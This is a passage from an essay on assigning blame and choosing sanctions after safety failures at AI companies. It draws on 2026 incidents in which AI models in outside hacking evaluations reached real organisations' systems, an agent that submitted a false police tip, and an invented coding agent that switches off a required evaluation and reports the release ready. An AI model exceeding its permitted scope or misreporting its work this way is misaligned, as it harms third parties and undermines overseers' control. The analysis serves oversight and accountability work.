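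The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to assign responsibility for severe risks at several levels of the organisation. A board committee might oversee the risks, while heads of research or product own them, a chief risk officer supports and monitors those owners, and auditors check that the system works. The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without the means to control a risk, its owner is only a convenient person to blame. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

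British finance has a much stricter system. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior bank executive to have a document listing their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the executive personally, but they must prove that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

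One case under this regime resembles the problem of outsourced AI tests. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that a contractor had built and would run, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. His job included checking that the contractor was ready, and he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the contractor properly.

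An AI company could copy the useful part of this regime without waiting for a law, by publishing the name of the executive accountable for outside evaluations and what that executive must check. The risk is that executives protect themselves with paperwork, and that an engineer who reports a problem has to get past several layers of managers who don't want a written record of it.

### The Irregular evaluations

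In the summer of 2026, several AI companies faced the question of who should have checked a contractor's work. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks that AI companies use to test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network.

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had gone beyond Irregular's simulation and entered the systems of three real organisations. In four of these runs, a model reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real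 systems. In the sixth, the model stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the search and told Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic initially reached two organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

In every case, Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. The companies explain this slightly differently. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and also wrote that a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional, and adds that Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real website, which their background check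 missed.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). He also cited time pressure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source familiar with the matter, who said instead that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. The source said that Irregular's evaluations typically had internet access and that it was unclear how each side expected them to run.

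A misconfiguration and a misunderstanding would lead to different judgements about the people involved. If both companies had agreed to seal the network and an Irregular engineer forgot a setting, her error was a lapse. If she skipped the setting because the results were due, she may have committed a violation, and her manager should explain the schedule. If nobody had agreed whether to seal the network, she may have done what she thought the customer wanted, and the fault lies mainly with whoever negotiated the test. Much like Nissenbaum's "bug", the word "misconfiguration" describes a machine and leaves out who configured it and on what instructions.

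The four questions show how much is still missing. The answers below rest on the companies' own accounts, and some of them are inferences.

| Who | Their job | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's engineers | To build the exercise and choose the fictional name | Apparently not that the name was real. What they knew about the connection is unclear. | The isolation settings and the name |
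| Irregular's managers | To agree the set-up with customers | Customers usually expected results within 48 to 72 hours. | The schedule and the written agreement |
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | To instruct the models and review the results | They had told the models there was no internet access, and hadn't confirmed it. | They could have tested the connection or listed the permitted targets. |
| Anthropic's executives | To decide how the company checks its contractors | Presumably that the models were running without their usual safeguards | They could have required checks before each test. |

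Anthropic could have stopped the tests, as it showed on 23 July. The public accounts don't establish whether an engineer at Irregular who had doubts could also have stopped them.

It would be unfair to blame a reviewer at either company just for missing the runs. Anthropic has said that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.99^6). Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when the test is going to plan. Checking the connection before the tests began would have been far easier than finding the consequences afterwards.

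### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture. Blameless postmortems, common in software companies, are reviews that look for causes without seeking culprits. This approach is sensible for engineers because each company repairs everything it can instead of waiting for the other. It doesn't settle who was at fault, and Anthropic didn't claim that it did.

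Anthropic became more critical of itself as it learned more. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. In its security drive that spring, the company had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of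 the time.

This revision moves some responsibility back to Anthropic. If a well-behaved model had been misled, most of the fault would lie with the people who left the connection open and those who failed to check it. If the model was reckless, the people who trained it and approved it for testing should also account for their decisions. Irregular is no less responsible, since a sealed network would have prevented the harm whatever the model's flaws.

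Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise is solvable, because models look for other routes when it isn't.
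- State what the model may and may not do, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. These practices make it much easier to identify a future departure. An Irregular engineer who started a test without verifying the connection could no longer say that nobody had asked her to. The published wording is less clear about whether Anthropic must also verify the connection. Two checks would be safer, provided that neither company skips its own because it relies on the other's.

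Irregular intends to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and to recheck its invented names before each run. OpenAI (2026), whose models were involved in a similar incident, promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, stop conditions and escalation.

### Four customers, one contractor

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. On 5 August, after a news report, Meta confirmed an incident. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CNN, as quoted by Willison. EconoTimes reports that the model altered a real website's database and that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

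Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google explained its silence by saying its safety measures had worked, because the model stopped each time it recognised that a company was real. It was good that the model stopped, but by then it had already got in. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

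Irregular regards all four disclosures as one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly treats them as a story about managing a supplier, rather than about four companies independently losing control of their models. This useful correction makes Meta's explanation look reasonable. But none of the four large customers' public accounts describes a check that found the open connection before a model did. Using the same contractor can explain why they had the same failure, but it doesn't excuse the customers who didn't inspect the contractor's work.

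Irregular's account also has gaps. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three incidents in three different scenarios. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* adds that Irregular's later post didn't give the total number of incidents.

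Members of Congress have asked for details that would establish who did what. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, told Meta that misconfigurations were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. She asked whether its teams had followed the internal approval procedures, what "accountability measures" had followed any deviation, and who may approve a test with reduced safeguards. Her last question is similar to one that British banks must answer in advance.

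Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, called Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter insufficient. He pointed out that the first known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, the company can't fairly sanction anyone for failing to review the logs, but it can ask which manager left the job unassigned.

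Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, and its staff may share confidential information with the investigators. None of the companies' public statements on these tests names an employee or mentions a sanction. The companies may have found only honest errors, or they may regard discipline as private.

### Volkswagen's engineers and Uber's driver

When prosecutors pursue individuals, they often start with people close to the act. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. The head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible and that it was not a corporate decision.

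James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a more senior manager who helped deceive the regulators, got seven years. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. He denies wrongdoing, and his German trial began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. In May 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison.

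Liang knew that the software would deceive regulators, so he would have failed the deliberate harm test, at least for the deception. But the company's first explanation still scapegoated the engineers, because it blamed only them. The pressure from Liang's superiors was a reason to give him a lighter sentence, but their guilt did not reduce his.

The Uber case is less clear. On 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

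They also criticised Uber at length. Its system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely checked recordings of its drivers to see whether they were paying attention.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

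In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for what the system did, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The description fits Vasquez only in part. Her whole job was to watch the road, Uber forbade drivers to use phones, and she could have put hers away. She has a poor defence under the foresight test. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and hardly checked on her. Because only Vasquez was prosecuted, she appeared to bear all of the responsibility.

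One way to test a charge of scapegoating is to imagine that everyone more senior had already received a fair penalty. If the individual would still deserve her own penalty, she isn't merely a scapegoat. Liang clearly would, and Vasquez probably would too, though perhaps for a lesser offence than homicide. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping a hacking evaluation in June 2026 probably would not, on the public facts, because nobody has shown that they broke a rule.

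### When a coding agent skips the step

AI companies increasingly put their developers in a position like the safety driver's. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to prepare a model for release. The required evaluation keeps crashing. The agent changes a setting so the release tool no longer waits for the evaluation, then reports that everything is ready. The developer approves the release.

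Agents can take such steps without being asked. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a Claude model told to perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. Anthropic responded by dropping some of these evaluations, taking others offline and restricting the agents' web tools.

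Punishing the AI agent would be meaningless, since restricting or retraining it is a repair rather than a punishment. The skipped evaluation is still a departure from the safety protocol, because the protocol binds the developer and the company. If the developer saw the agent's change and approved it, she departed from the protocol as knowingly as if she had made the change herself. If she had told the agent to release the model that night whatever it took, she took the risk that it would break a rule, even if she didn't choose which one.

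Perhaps more often, the developer will have given the agent sensible instructions and missed the change it made. If an agent produces 300 changes in a day, a developer who spends eight hours doing nothing but reviewing them has 96 seconds for each. Her approval therefore shows little about what she knew. A company that calls this supervision has created a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

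The agent's own explanation can be misleading. Anthropic tested automated monitors on the records of its incidents and found that one kind would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate alerts about flawed training environments as false alarms.

A company can reasonably ask less of the developer. She should tell the agent which steps it must not skip, and phrase them as instructions, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do. Before approving a release, she should look up the evaluation's result in a record that the agent can't edit. She should also stop the agent if it tries to change its own permissions or reports success suspiciously early.

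The company has to make it possible for a developer to oversee a coding agent. It can stop the agent from changing release rules, flag the few changes that affect safety, and give the developer enough time and authority to reject them. The EU AI Act sets a similar standard for high-risk systems, requiring human overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most coding agents don't fall under that rule, but a company would find it hard to justify giving its own developers less.

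Before blaming anyone, the company can run a realistic exercise, as it would for slips with the release tool. It could give 12 developers a normal day's work that includes a hidden, harmless change switching off a mock evaluation. If ten of them approve the change, missing it is a normal result of how the company designed the job. If all 12 take the minute needed to open the evaluation record before approving the release, a developer who skipped that step has much less of an excuse.

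## Choosing the sanction: a skipped evaluation worked through

Once managers know what each person contributed to a departure, they have to decide how to respond to each. The mildest response is support, such as a few days off after a distressing incident. Coaching is a conversation about a risk the person did not see or thought was small, while retraining teaches a rule or skill she lacks. Closer supervision might mean that a colleague checks her releases for a few months. The company can also remove her authority to release models, give her a written warning, dismiss her, or refer her to the police or another authority.

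Removing the engineer's release authority only until she finishes retraining is not a sanction, but removing it permanently as a penalty is, and managers should tell her which they intend. Coaching can also turn into discipline without anyone admitting it. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, an article on medication safety, distinguishes coaching from counselling, which is often the first disciplinary step and warns an employee that she must change to keep her job. A manager who "coaches" an engineer and then files a note to use against her later has in effect given her a warning.

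### Console, coach or discipline

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked in aviation safety before healthcare, divides unsafe acts into three kinds. His slides in NERC's *Just Culture* match each kind with a response.

| Behaviour | What the person did | Response | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Did something other than what she meant to do or should have done, without choosing to | Console | She picks the wrong server from a menu. |
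| At-risk behaviour | Chose a shortcut without recognising the risk, or wrongly believing it was justified | Coach | She stops an evaluation at 90% because the rest has never mattered. |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | She releases a model after reading that it helps people break into hospital networks. |

A penalty can't deter an error that a developer did not choose, so consoling her makes sense even if she released an untested model. UMMS, an American hospital group, also tells managers in its decision tree to look for a system failure, whichever of the three labels they reach.

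The hardest distinction to draw is between at-risk and reckless behaviour. According to ECRI, employers should ask whether the person knew about the risk, but many wrongly treat every knowing breach of a rule as reckless. Someone who is reckless usually also knows that her colleagues don't behave this way, and often acts for her own benefit, whereas at-risk behaviour is often an attempt to help a patient or a colleague. Reading the rule aloud to the developer is poor coaching, because she probably knows it already. Her manager would do better to explain what the last 10% of the evaluation can detect, find out why she stopped early, and end any praise she gets for finishing ahead of schedule.

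Marx thinks local norms help determine what counts as reckless. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he says everyone would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing in, yet doctors on rounds probably follow hand hygiene standards only about half the time and nobody disciplines them. A hospital can declare a shortcut reckless, but only if it acts on every case, because employees will test whether the hospital is serious.

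Negligence doesn't fit neatly into the three categories. In *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), Marx quotes both sides of the argument over whether to punish people who should have noticed a risk but didn't. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought the threat of punishment gives people a reason to take care before they act. Critics reply that people can't respond to a threat when they don't realise it applies to them. Marx leans towards leniency because employers learn more from people who feel safe reporting. He says evidence from aviation and industrial safety supports this, but gives no figures.

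### Keeping the response in proportion

The sanction should depend on how culpable the person was, not on how much harm followed. Marx describes a Texas hospital that did nearly the opposite. It gave nurses points for medication errors, adding 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse who put the wrong low-risk drug on a patient's skin might score 8 points for the error itself. If the patient was unharmed, her total of 13 would lead to coaching. If the patient died, her total of 78 could get her dismissed for gross negligence. Marx points out that under such a system a drunk but lucky nurse could keep her job while a sober, well-meaning one lost hers.

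Similar acts should lead to similar responses, whoever commits them. *Making Just Culture a Reality* (Page, 2007) describes managers' frustration at judging someone for a choice that many others had made without causing harm or facing consequences. Marx found that hospital staff had radically different views about accountability for missed handwashing depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had missed it. An AI company should check whether it would treat its best-known researcher the same way it proposes to treat a junior engineer.

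Mitigating circumstances count only for the acts they help to explain. In one exercise from NHS England's *Scenarios to support training in using a just culture guide* (2018), a pharmacist dispensed the wrong epilepsy drug. When his delivery driver rang to ask whether the packaging had changed, he told her it probably had. His wife had just told him that the hospital wanted to see her urgently about a blood test. His worry helps to explain why he dismissed the driver's question, but he had presumably picked the wrong drug before his wife called.

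Managers also have to consider what colleagues will report in future. According to Marx, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health told Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2% to 3% of major errors. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Jasmine Wang wrote that staff would conclude they "could be next, without being told why", according to KJZZ. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns, but employees who don't know why a colleague was dismissed may still keep quiet.

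Encouraging honest reporting doesn't always mean being lenient. If a company tolerates false reports, it can't learn from the honest ones because it can't tell them apart.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a company forbids the release of any model until it has evaluated how much the final version would help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation takes five days, but the director has scheduled the release in three. An engineer releases the model on the third day, and nobody has run the evaluation.

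The schedule is plausible. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o in a single week. A member of the company's preparedness team said that practice runs had made this enough time, but that the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

In the invented company, the last ten releases all waited for the evaluation, and the director has postponed a release both times anyone asked. So the rule is workable, though somebody has to ask. The four variants differ in what the engineer knew and did:

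- **A.** The evaluation ran on a version from two weeks earlier. The rule doesn't state whether later adjustments make a new "final model", and the engineer sincerely thinks the earlier results count. Six of 12 peers read the rule the same way.
- **B.** The company has clarified that any change requires a new run, and she knows this. Her lead tells her to release the model anyway, because the earlier version passed comfortably. She obeys, as 9 of 12 peers say they would.
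- **C.** The rule is equally clear. Her lead offers to ask for more time, but she declines and records a pass for a test that never ran. Only 1 of 12 peers would do this.
- **D.** The facts are the same as in B, except that she has been awake for 30 hours because of the company's rota.

The lead in B needs to be judged separately. The evaluation team had warned him that the final stage of training included thousands of biology papers, so the earlier results were no longer reliable. He replied that they could fix any problem after launch, and he didn't tell the engineer about the warning. When the company asks ten other leads, two say they would have given the same order.

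### The case under the 2018 guide

NHS England told trainers to apply the 2018 guide to one act by one person at a time and to stop at the first recommendation. In C, the act is recording the false pass, and the protocol is the company's requirement to record results truthfully. A dash in the table marks a question that managers never reach.

| 2018 question | A | B | C | D | Lead in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
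| 1a. Intention to cause harm? | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2a. Substance abuse? | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2b. Physical ill health? | No | No | No | No, if exhaustion isn't an illness | No |
| 2c. Mental ill health? | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3a. Did a protocol or accepted practice apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3b. Was it workable and in routine use? | No, half the team read it differently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
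| 3c. Did the person knowingly depart from it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4a. Would peers have done the same? | – | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4b. Did the person miss training that peers received? | – | No | No | No | No |
| 4c. Did seniors fail to supervise? | – | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5a. Significant mitigating circumstances? | – | – | No | – | No |
| **Path ends at** | **Foresight** | **Substitution** | **Mitigation** | **Substitution** | **Mitigation** |
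| **Recommendation** | Singling her out is unlikely to be appropriate. | Singling her out is unlikely to be appropriate. | Management action, which could include discipline | Singling her out is unlikely to be appropriate. | Management action, which could include discipline |

The engineer in A exits the decision process at the foresight test because she did not knowingly break the rule and the company had not made the rule clear. Managers should still check that she was sincere. In another of NHS England's exercises, a doctor tells a nurse he has done "the training" for checking feeding tubes, though he knows he hasn't completed the hospital's own course. If the engineer had written to a friend that the old results "technically" counted, she would look more like that doctor.

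If the director had refused to move the date, the engineer in B would have left the sequence of questions one step earlier. In C, a fixed date would not have helped, because it would not have prevented anyone from writing "not run" in the record.

Suppose nine of the 12 peers would also have recorded a false pass. An NHS England exercise describes a similar problem in a maternity unit, where midwives countersigned painkiller injections they had not watched. The midwives said one policy required them to go with the colleague giving the injection, while another forbade them to leave a woman in labour. Their signatures were false, but the practice was normal in the unit. An AI company that discovered a similar habit would have to treat it as a failure of its whole record-keeping system, and might still have to investigate individual records for fraud.

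### The case under the 2025 tool

In this example, the company treats the untested release as a safety incident and has met the 2025 tool's other conditions for use, including starting a systems-based review.

| 2025 question | A | B | C | D | Lead in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Would peers have done the same? | Unsure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1b. Did the person get the peers' training? | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
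| 1c. Have managers considered the person's background? | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 1d. Was supervision as expected? | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 2a. Did a protocol or accepted practice apply? | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 2b. Was it workable, and did it reflect accepted practice? | No | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| On returning to the system review: any remaining suspicion of recklessness, wilful neglect or malice? | No | No | – | No | – |
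| 3. Any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intention to harm? | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 4a. Substance use? | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4b. Physical or mental ill health? | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Significant mitigating circumstances? | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Path ends at** | **Foresight** | **Substitution** | **Deliberate harm** | **Substitution** | **Deliberate harm** |
| **Response** | Return to the system review | Return to the system review | Company guidance on serious misconduct, perhaps with referral | Return to the system review | Company guidance on serious misconduct, perhaps with referral |

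On these facts, both versions direct managers away from a sanction in A, B and D and allow one in C and for the lead. But the two versions follow different paths, and a small change in the facts can produce different results.

The effect of the order is clearest in D. If managers count 30 hours without sleep as physical ill health, the 2018 path ends at the second test, before they reach the question about her peers, and the company follows its health guidance, probably with a referral to occupational health. In 2025 the peers' answers end the path before managers reach the health question. Either order can leave out half the explanation. Managers following the 2018 order could treat a lead's improper instruction as one tired engineer's medical problem, while under the 2025 order nobody has to ask how long she had been awake, unless it comes up in the system review.

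Exhaustion doesn't fit the health test well anyway. ECRI lists fatigue among the personal factors that make errors more likely, but it lists tiring staffing patterns among the environmental ones. The company's rota caused this engineer's fatigue, so she should go home and sleep, and the company should change the rota. Obeying was also a decision rather than a slip, and most rested peers would have made the same one, so tiredness may explain little about why she did it.

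The other differences come from the wording of the questions. If the engineer in A had misread a rule that was clear to everyone else, her path through the 2018 questions would still end at the foresight test, but her path through the 2025 questions could reach the final recommendation, which allows discipline. The managers should choose retraining, since a misreading is an error.

Suppose the engineer in C had severe depression when she recorded the false pass. Nobody in 2018 would have thought she meant to cause harm, so managers would have gone on to the health test and stopped there. In 2025 they would probably stop at the broader question about recklessness, before asking about her health. Managers should ask anyway, because her illness could change what she deserves and what she needs.

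The broader 2025 question is better in a different version of B. Suppose the engineer had read the warning about the biology papers and dismissed it, but nine peers would have done the same. The 2018 path would still end at the substitution test, while the 2025 tool would let managers continue because they suspect recklessness.

### Coaching the team and disciplining the lead

The engineer in B needs coaching, but so do the nine peers who would have obeyed. Coaching only her would imply that she had done something unusual. The coaching should cover what the evaluation looks for, why an earlier version's results can mislead, and how to ask the director for more time. The company should also let engineers block a release without their lead's permission. Otherwise they will still obey, and the coaching will only make them feel guilty about it.

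NHS England has trainers examine a senior's order and a junior's silence separately. In one exercise, a doctor overrules a nurse who wants to stop at the nearest ward for oxygen, and the nurse decides that arguing would waste time the patient doesn't have. Trainers can assess both choices, as well as the conduct of the people who had earlier sent a confusing email about who should switch on the oxygen. The engineer in B had three days to object rather than a few seconds, so her silence is harder to defend than the nurse's. The director should also explain why he set a date that left no time for the evaluation.

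The lead is more culpable than the engineer because he read the warning, kept it from her and used his authority to get the model released. Without the warning, he would look less reckless. In 2025 his case would then go through the health and mitigation questions to the final recommendation, which still allows discipline.

Dismissal would be defensible for both him and the engineer in C. He knowingly exposed the public to a danger, and she made it impossible for anyone relying on the record to notice one. If either had corrected the problem before anyone relied on what they had done, the company might instead give that person a final warning and permanently remove their release authority. If it dismissed her but only warned him, his seniority would not be enough to justify the difference.

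Marx contrasts this approach, which disciplines people according to the risks they knowingly took, with discipline based on rules. America's aviation regulator, for example, takes no action against a pilot's licence after some self-reported violations, but only if they were inadvertent. By that standard, the engineer could be sanctioned in B, C and D, because she knowingly broke a rule in each. One American airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved knowing violations of company policy, most of them habits that staff had not recognised as dangerous. If an AI company punished every knowing violation, the engineer in B would have an incentive to claim that she thought the evaluation had finished.

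### Should the outcome change the sanction?

If the model in C turns out to be harmless, every answer stays the same, because none of the questions in either NHS version concerns how much harm followed. In a similar example from Marx, a laboratory technologist who disliked her supervisor forged a colleague's initials to avoid asking for a unit of blood to be checked. The blood was correct and the patient was fine, but Marx still classes her conduct as reckless. NHS England likewise tells trainers that false entries in a drugs register count as criminal even if no patient was affected.

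Now suppose that in B someone uses the model to make a toxin, and people die. The answers again stay the same if managers use those they collected from her peers before the deaths. If they ask again afterwards, fewer peers may admit that they would have obeyed. Marx also describes a new phlebotomist (someone who draws blood) who labelled samples away from the bedside so that she could turn off the lights for an annoyed patient. She accidentally labelled someone else's blood too, and the patient had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx doesn't consider her reckless, because she did not recognise a serious risk. In his two examples, the less culpable person caused the greater harm.

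Many people would object that deaths must make some difference. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called the underlying problem moral luck. We think a drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement is foolish and dangerous, but if a child happens to be standing there, we blame him for a death, though he drove no worse. The law also punishes a driver who kills far more severely, as Marx acknowledges.

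The case for following the law's example is strongest in C. The engineer gambled with other people's lives, knowing that nobody had tested the model. She can hardly complain that she must answer for the result, just as a gambler can't refuse to pay because he might have won. If the company gives her the same penalty as someone whose false pass did no harm, the victims' families may also feel that it has ignored their loss.

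The gambling argument can't justify punishing the engineer in B more severely, because she did not knowingly gamble with anyone's life. Even in C, it leads to a bad policy. If 1 in 50 untested models proves dangerous, a company that dismisses people only for false passes that cause harm will spare 49 of every 50 people who record a false pass, and staff will learn that they probably won't be dismissed for it. If dismissal is the right penalty for a false pass that leads to deaths, the company should also be willing to impose it for one that doesn't.

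Victims have claims, but punishing one engineer more harshly is a poor way to meet them. Marx recommends keeping compensation separate from discipline. In New Zealand, for example, a public scheme compensates injured patients, while a regulator deals with reckless doctors. Families need explanations too. Joanne Hughes, a bereaved parent and patient representative quoted by NHS England, says families who ask who was responsible often want to know what happened and why. Other families want punishment, and managers shouldn't tell them what they ought to feel. But their loss doesn't make the engineer in B more culpable than she was on the night of the release.

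Serious harm can still change what the company does. The company may have to call the police, notify the state, compensate victims and investigate at greater length. Investigators may also find evidence about what the engineer knew, which can properly change the verdict. The company should look after the engineer too. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no bystander would. The engineer in B may feel something similar, and a penalty would not help her or the victims.

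| Variant | Decisive question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Did she knowingly break a clear, workable rule? No. | Console her and clarify the rule for everyone. |
| B | Would her peers have obeyed the lead? Yes, 9 of 12. | Coach the whole team and let engineers block releases. |
| B, with serious harm | The same | The same for discipline, plus support for her and help for the victims |
| Lead in B | Did he knowingly disregard a serious risk? Yes. | Dismissal, or a final warning and permanent loss of release authority |
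| C | Did she knowingly record a false result when peers would not? Yes. | Dismissal, or a final warning and permanent loss of release authority; refer suspected fraud |
| C, with no harm | The same | The same |
| D | Would her peers have obeyed the lead? Yes, 9 of 12. | Send her home to rest, change the rota, and coach the team as in B. |

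## Whether the tests are fair, consistent and good for safety

The tests gave clear answers in the skipped-evaluation example because its facts were invented. Real managers have to work from less clear records, and two of them might disagree about the same engineer. Even if they agree, they could be treating some groups of staff more harshly than others, or making people afraid to speak up.

### Do different managers reach the same verdict?

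The obvious way to test consistency is to have a hundred managers independently judge the same case file with the same decision tree, then count the verdicts. Researchers have rarely done anything like this. The largest recent study, *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, gave people definitions instead of a decision tree.

In that study, 449 people in Spain watched short animated videos of medical incidents. Most were health professionals or managers, and the rest included patient representatives and journalists. Working alone, they sorted each person's behaviour into Marx's three kinds: honest error, at-risk and reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' own 48% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. They did best on reckless behaviour (67%) and worst on at-risk behaviour (46%). This is worrying for an engineer whose conduct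 falls between at-risk and reckless, because at-risk behaviour leads to coaching and reckless behaviour to discipline.

The researchers chose borderline cases, so clear cases would probably produce more agreement. They also settled the "right" answers by consensus, so the 48% measures how often people agreed with the researchers, not with each other. On the other hand, none of the videos ended in a death, and people would be tempted to judge by the outcome in real cases that did.

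In a study of airlines, *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, Schuit and Scott (2021) asked ten pilots and seven managers to apply a version of Reason's tree to an incident they knew about. All of them struggled except two managers who had used a similar chart before. One pilot objected that the tree was a judgemental tool "and we are no judges".

Schuit and Scott then surveyed 291 pilots and 41 managers, mostly in Europe.

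| Survey answer | Pilots | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear where the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour lies. | 71% | 49% |
| It is clear to pilots which actions could lead to repercussions. | 46% | 45% |
| The airline applies standards of accountability consistently. | 49% | 53% |
| A decision tree would be a good way to decide on culpability. | 75% | 76% |

Three-quarters of each group surveyed liked the idea of a decision tree, but about half of the managers, who would have to use it, didn't know where the line was between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The survey asked for opinions and didn't test how people would judge cases, and only 37% of those invited replied. Still, an engineer would have reason to worry if half of her company's managers didn't know this either.

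People also disagree about simpler questions than blame. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports that when nurses in Korea rated the harm caused by various incidents, their agreement was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Two earlier studies found 0.45 and 0.48. If trained staff disagree about how badly a patient was hurt, they will probably disagree even more about what a colleague was thinking.

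Practice may make decisions more consistent. *How We Do It* (2019) describes regular sessions in which radiology managers worked through cases together, and concludes that continuing training can help them make more uniform decisions. According to Magnin (2024), the French railway company SNCF adopted a five-step booklet for its whole group after users in a trial said it helped them deal with unsafe behaviour, but their approval doesn't show that two users would reach the same verdict about the same case.

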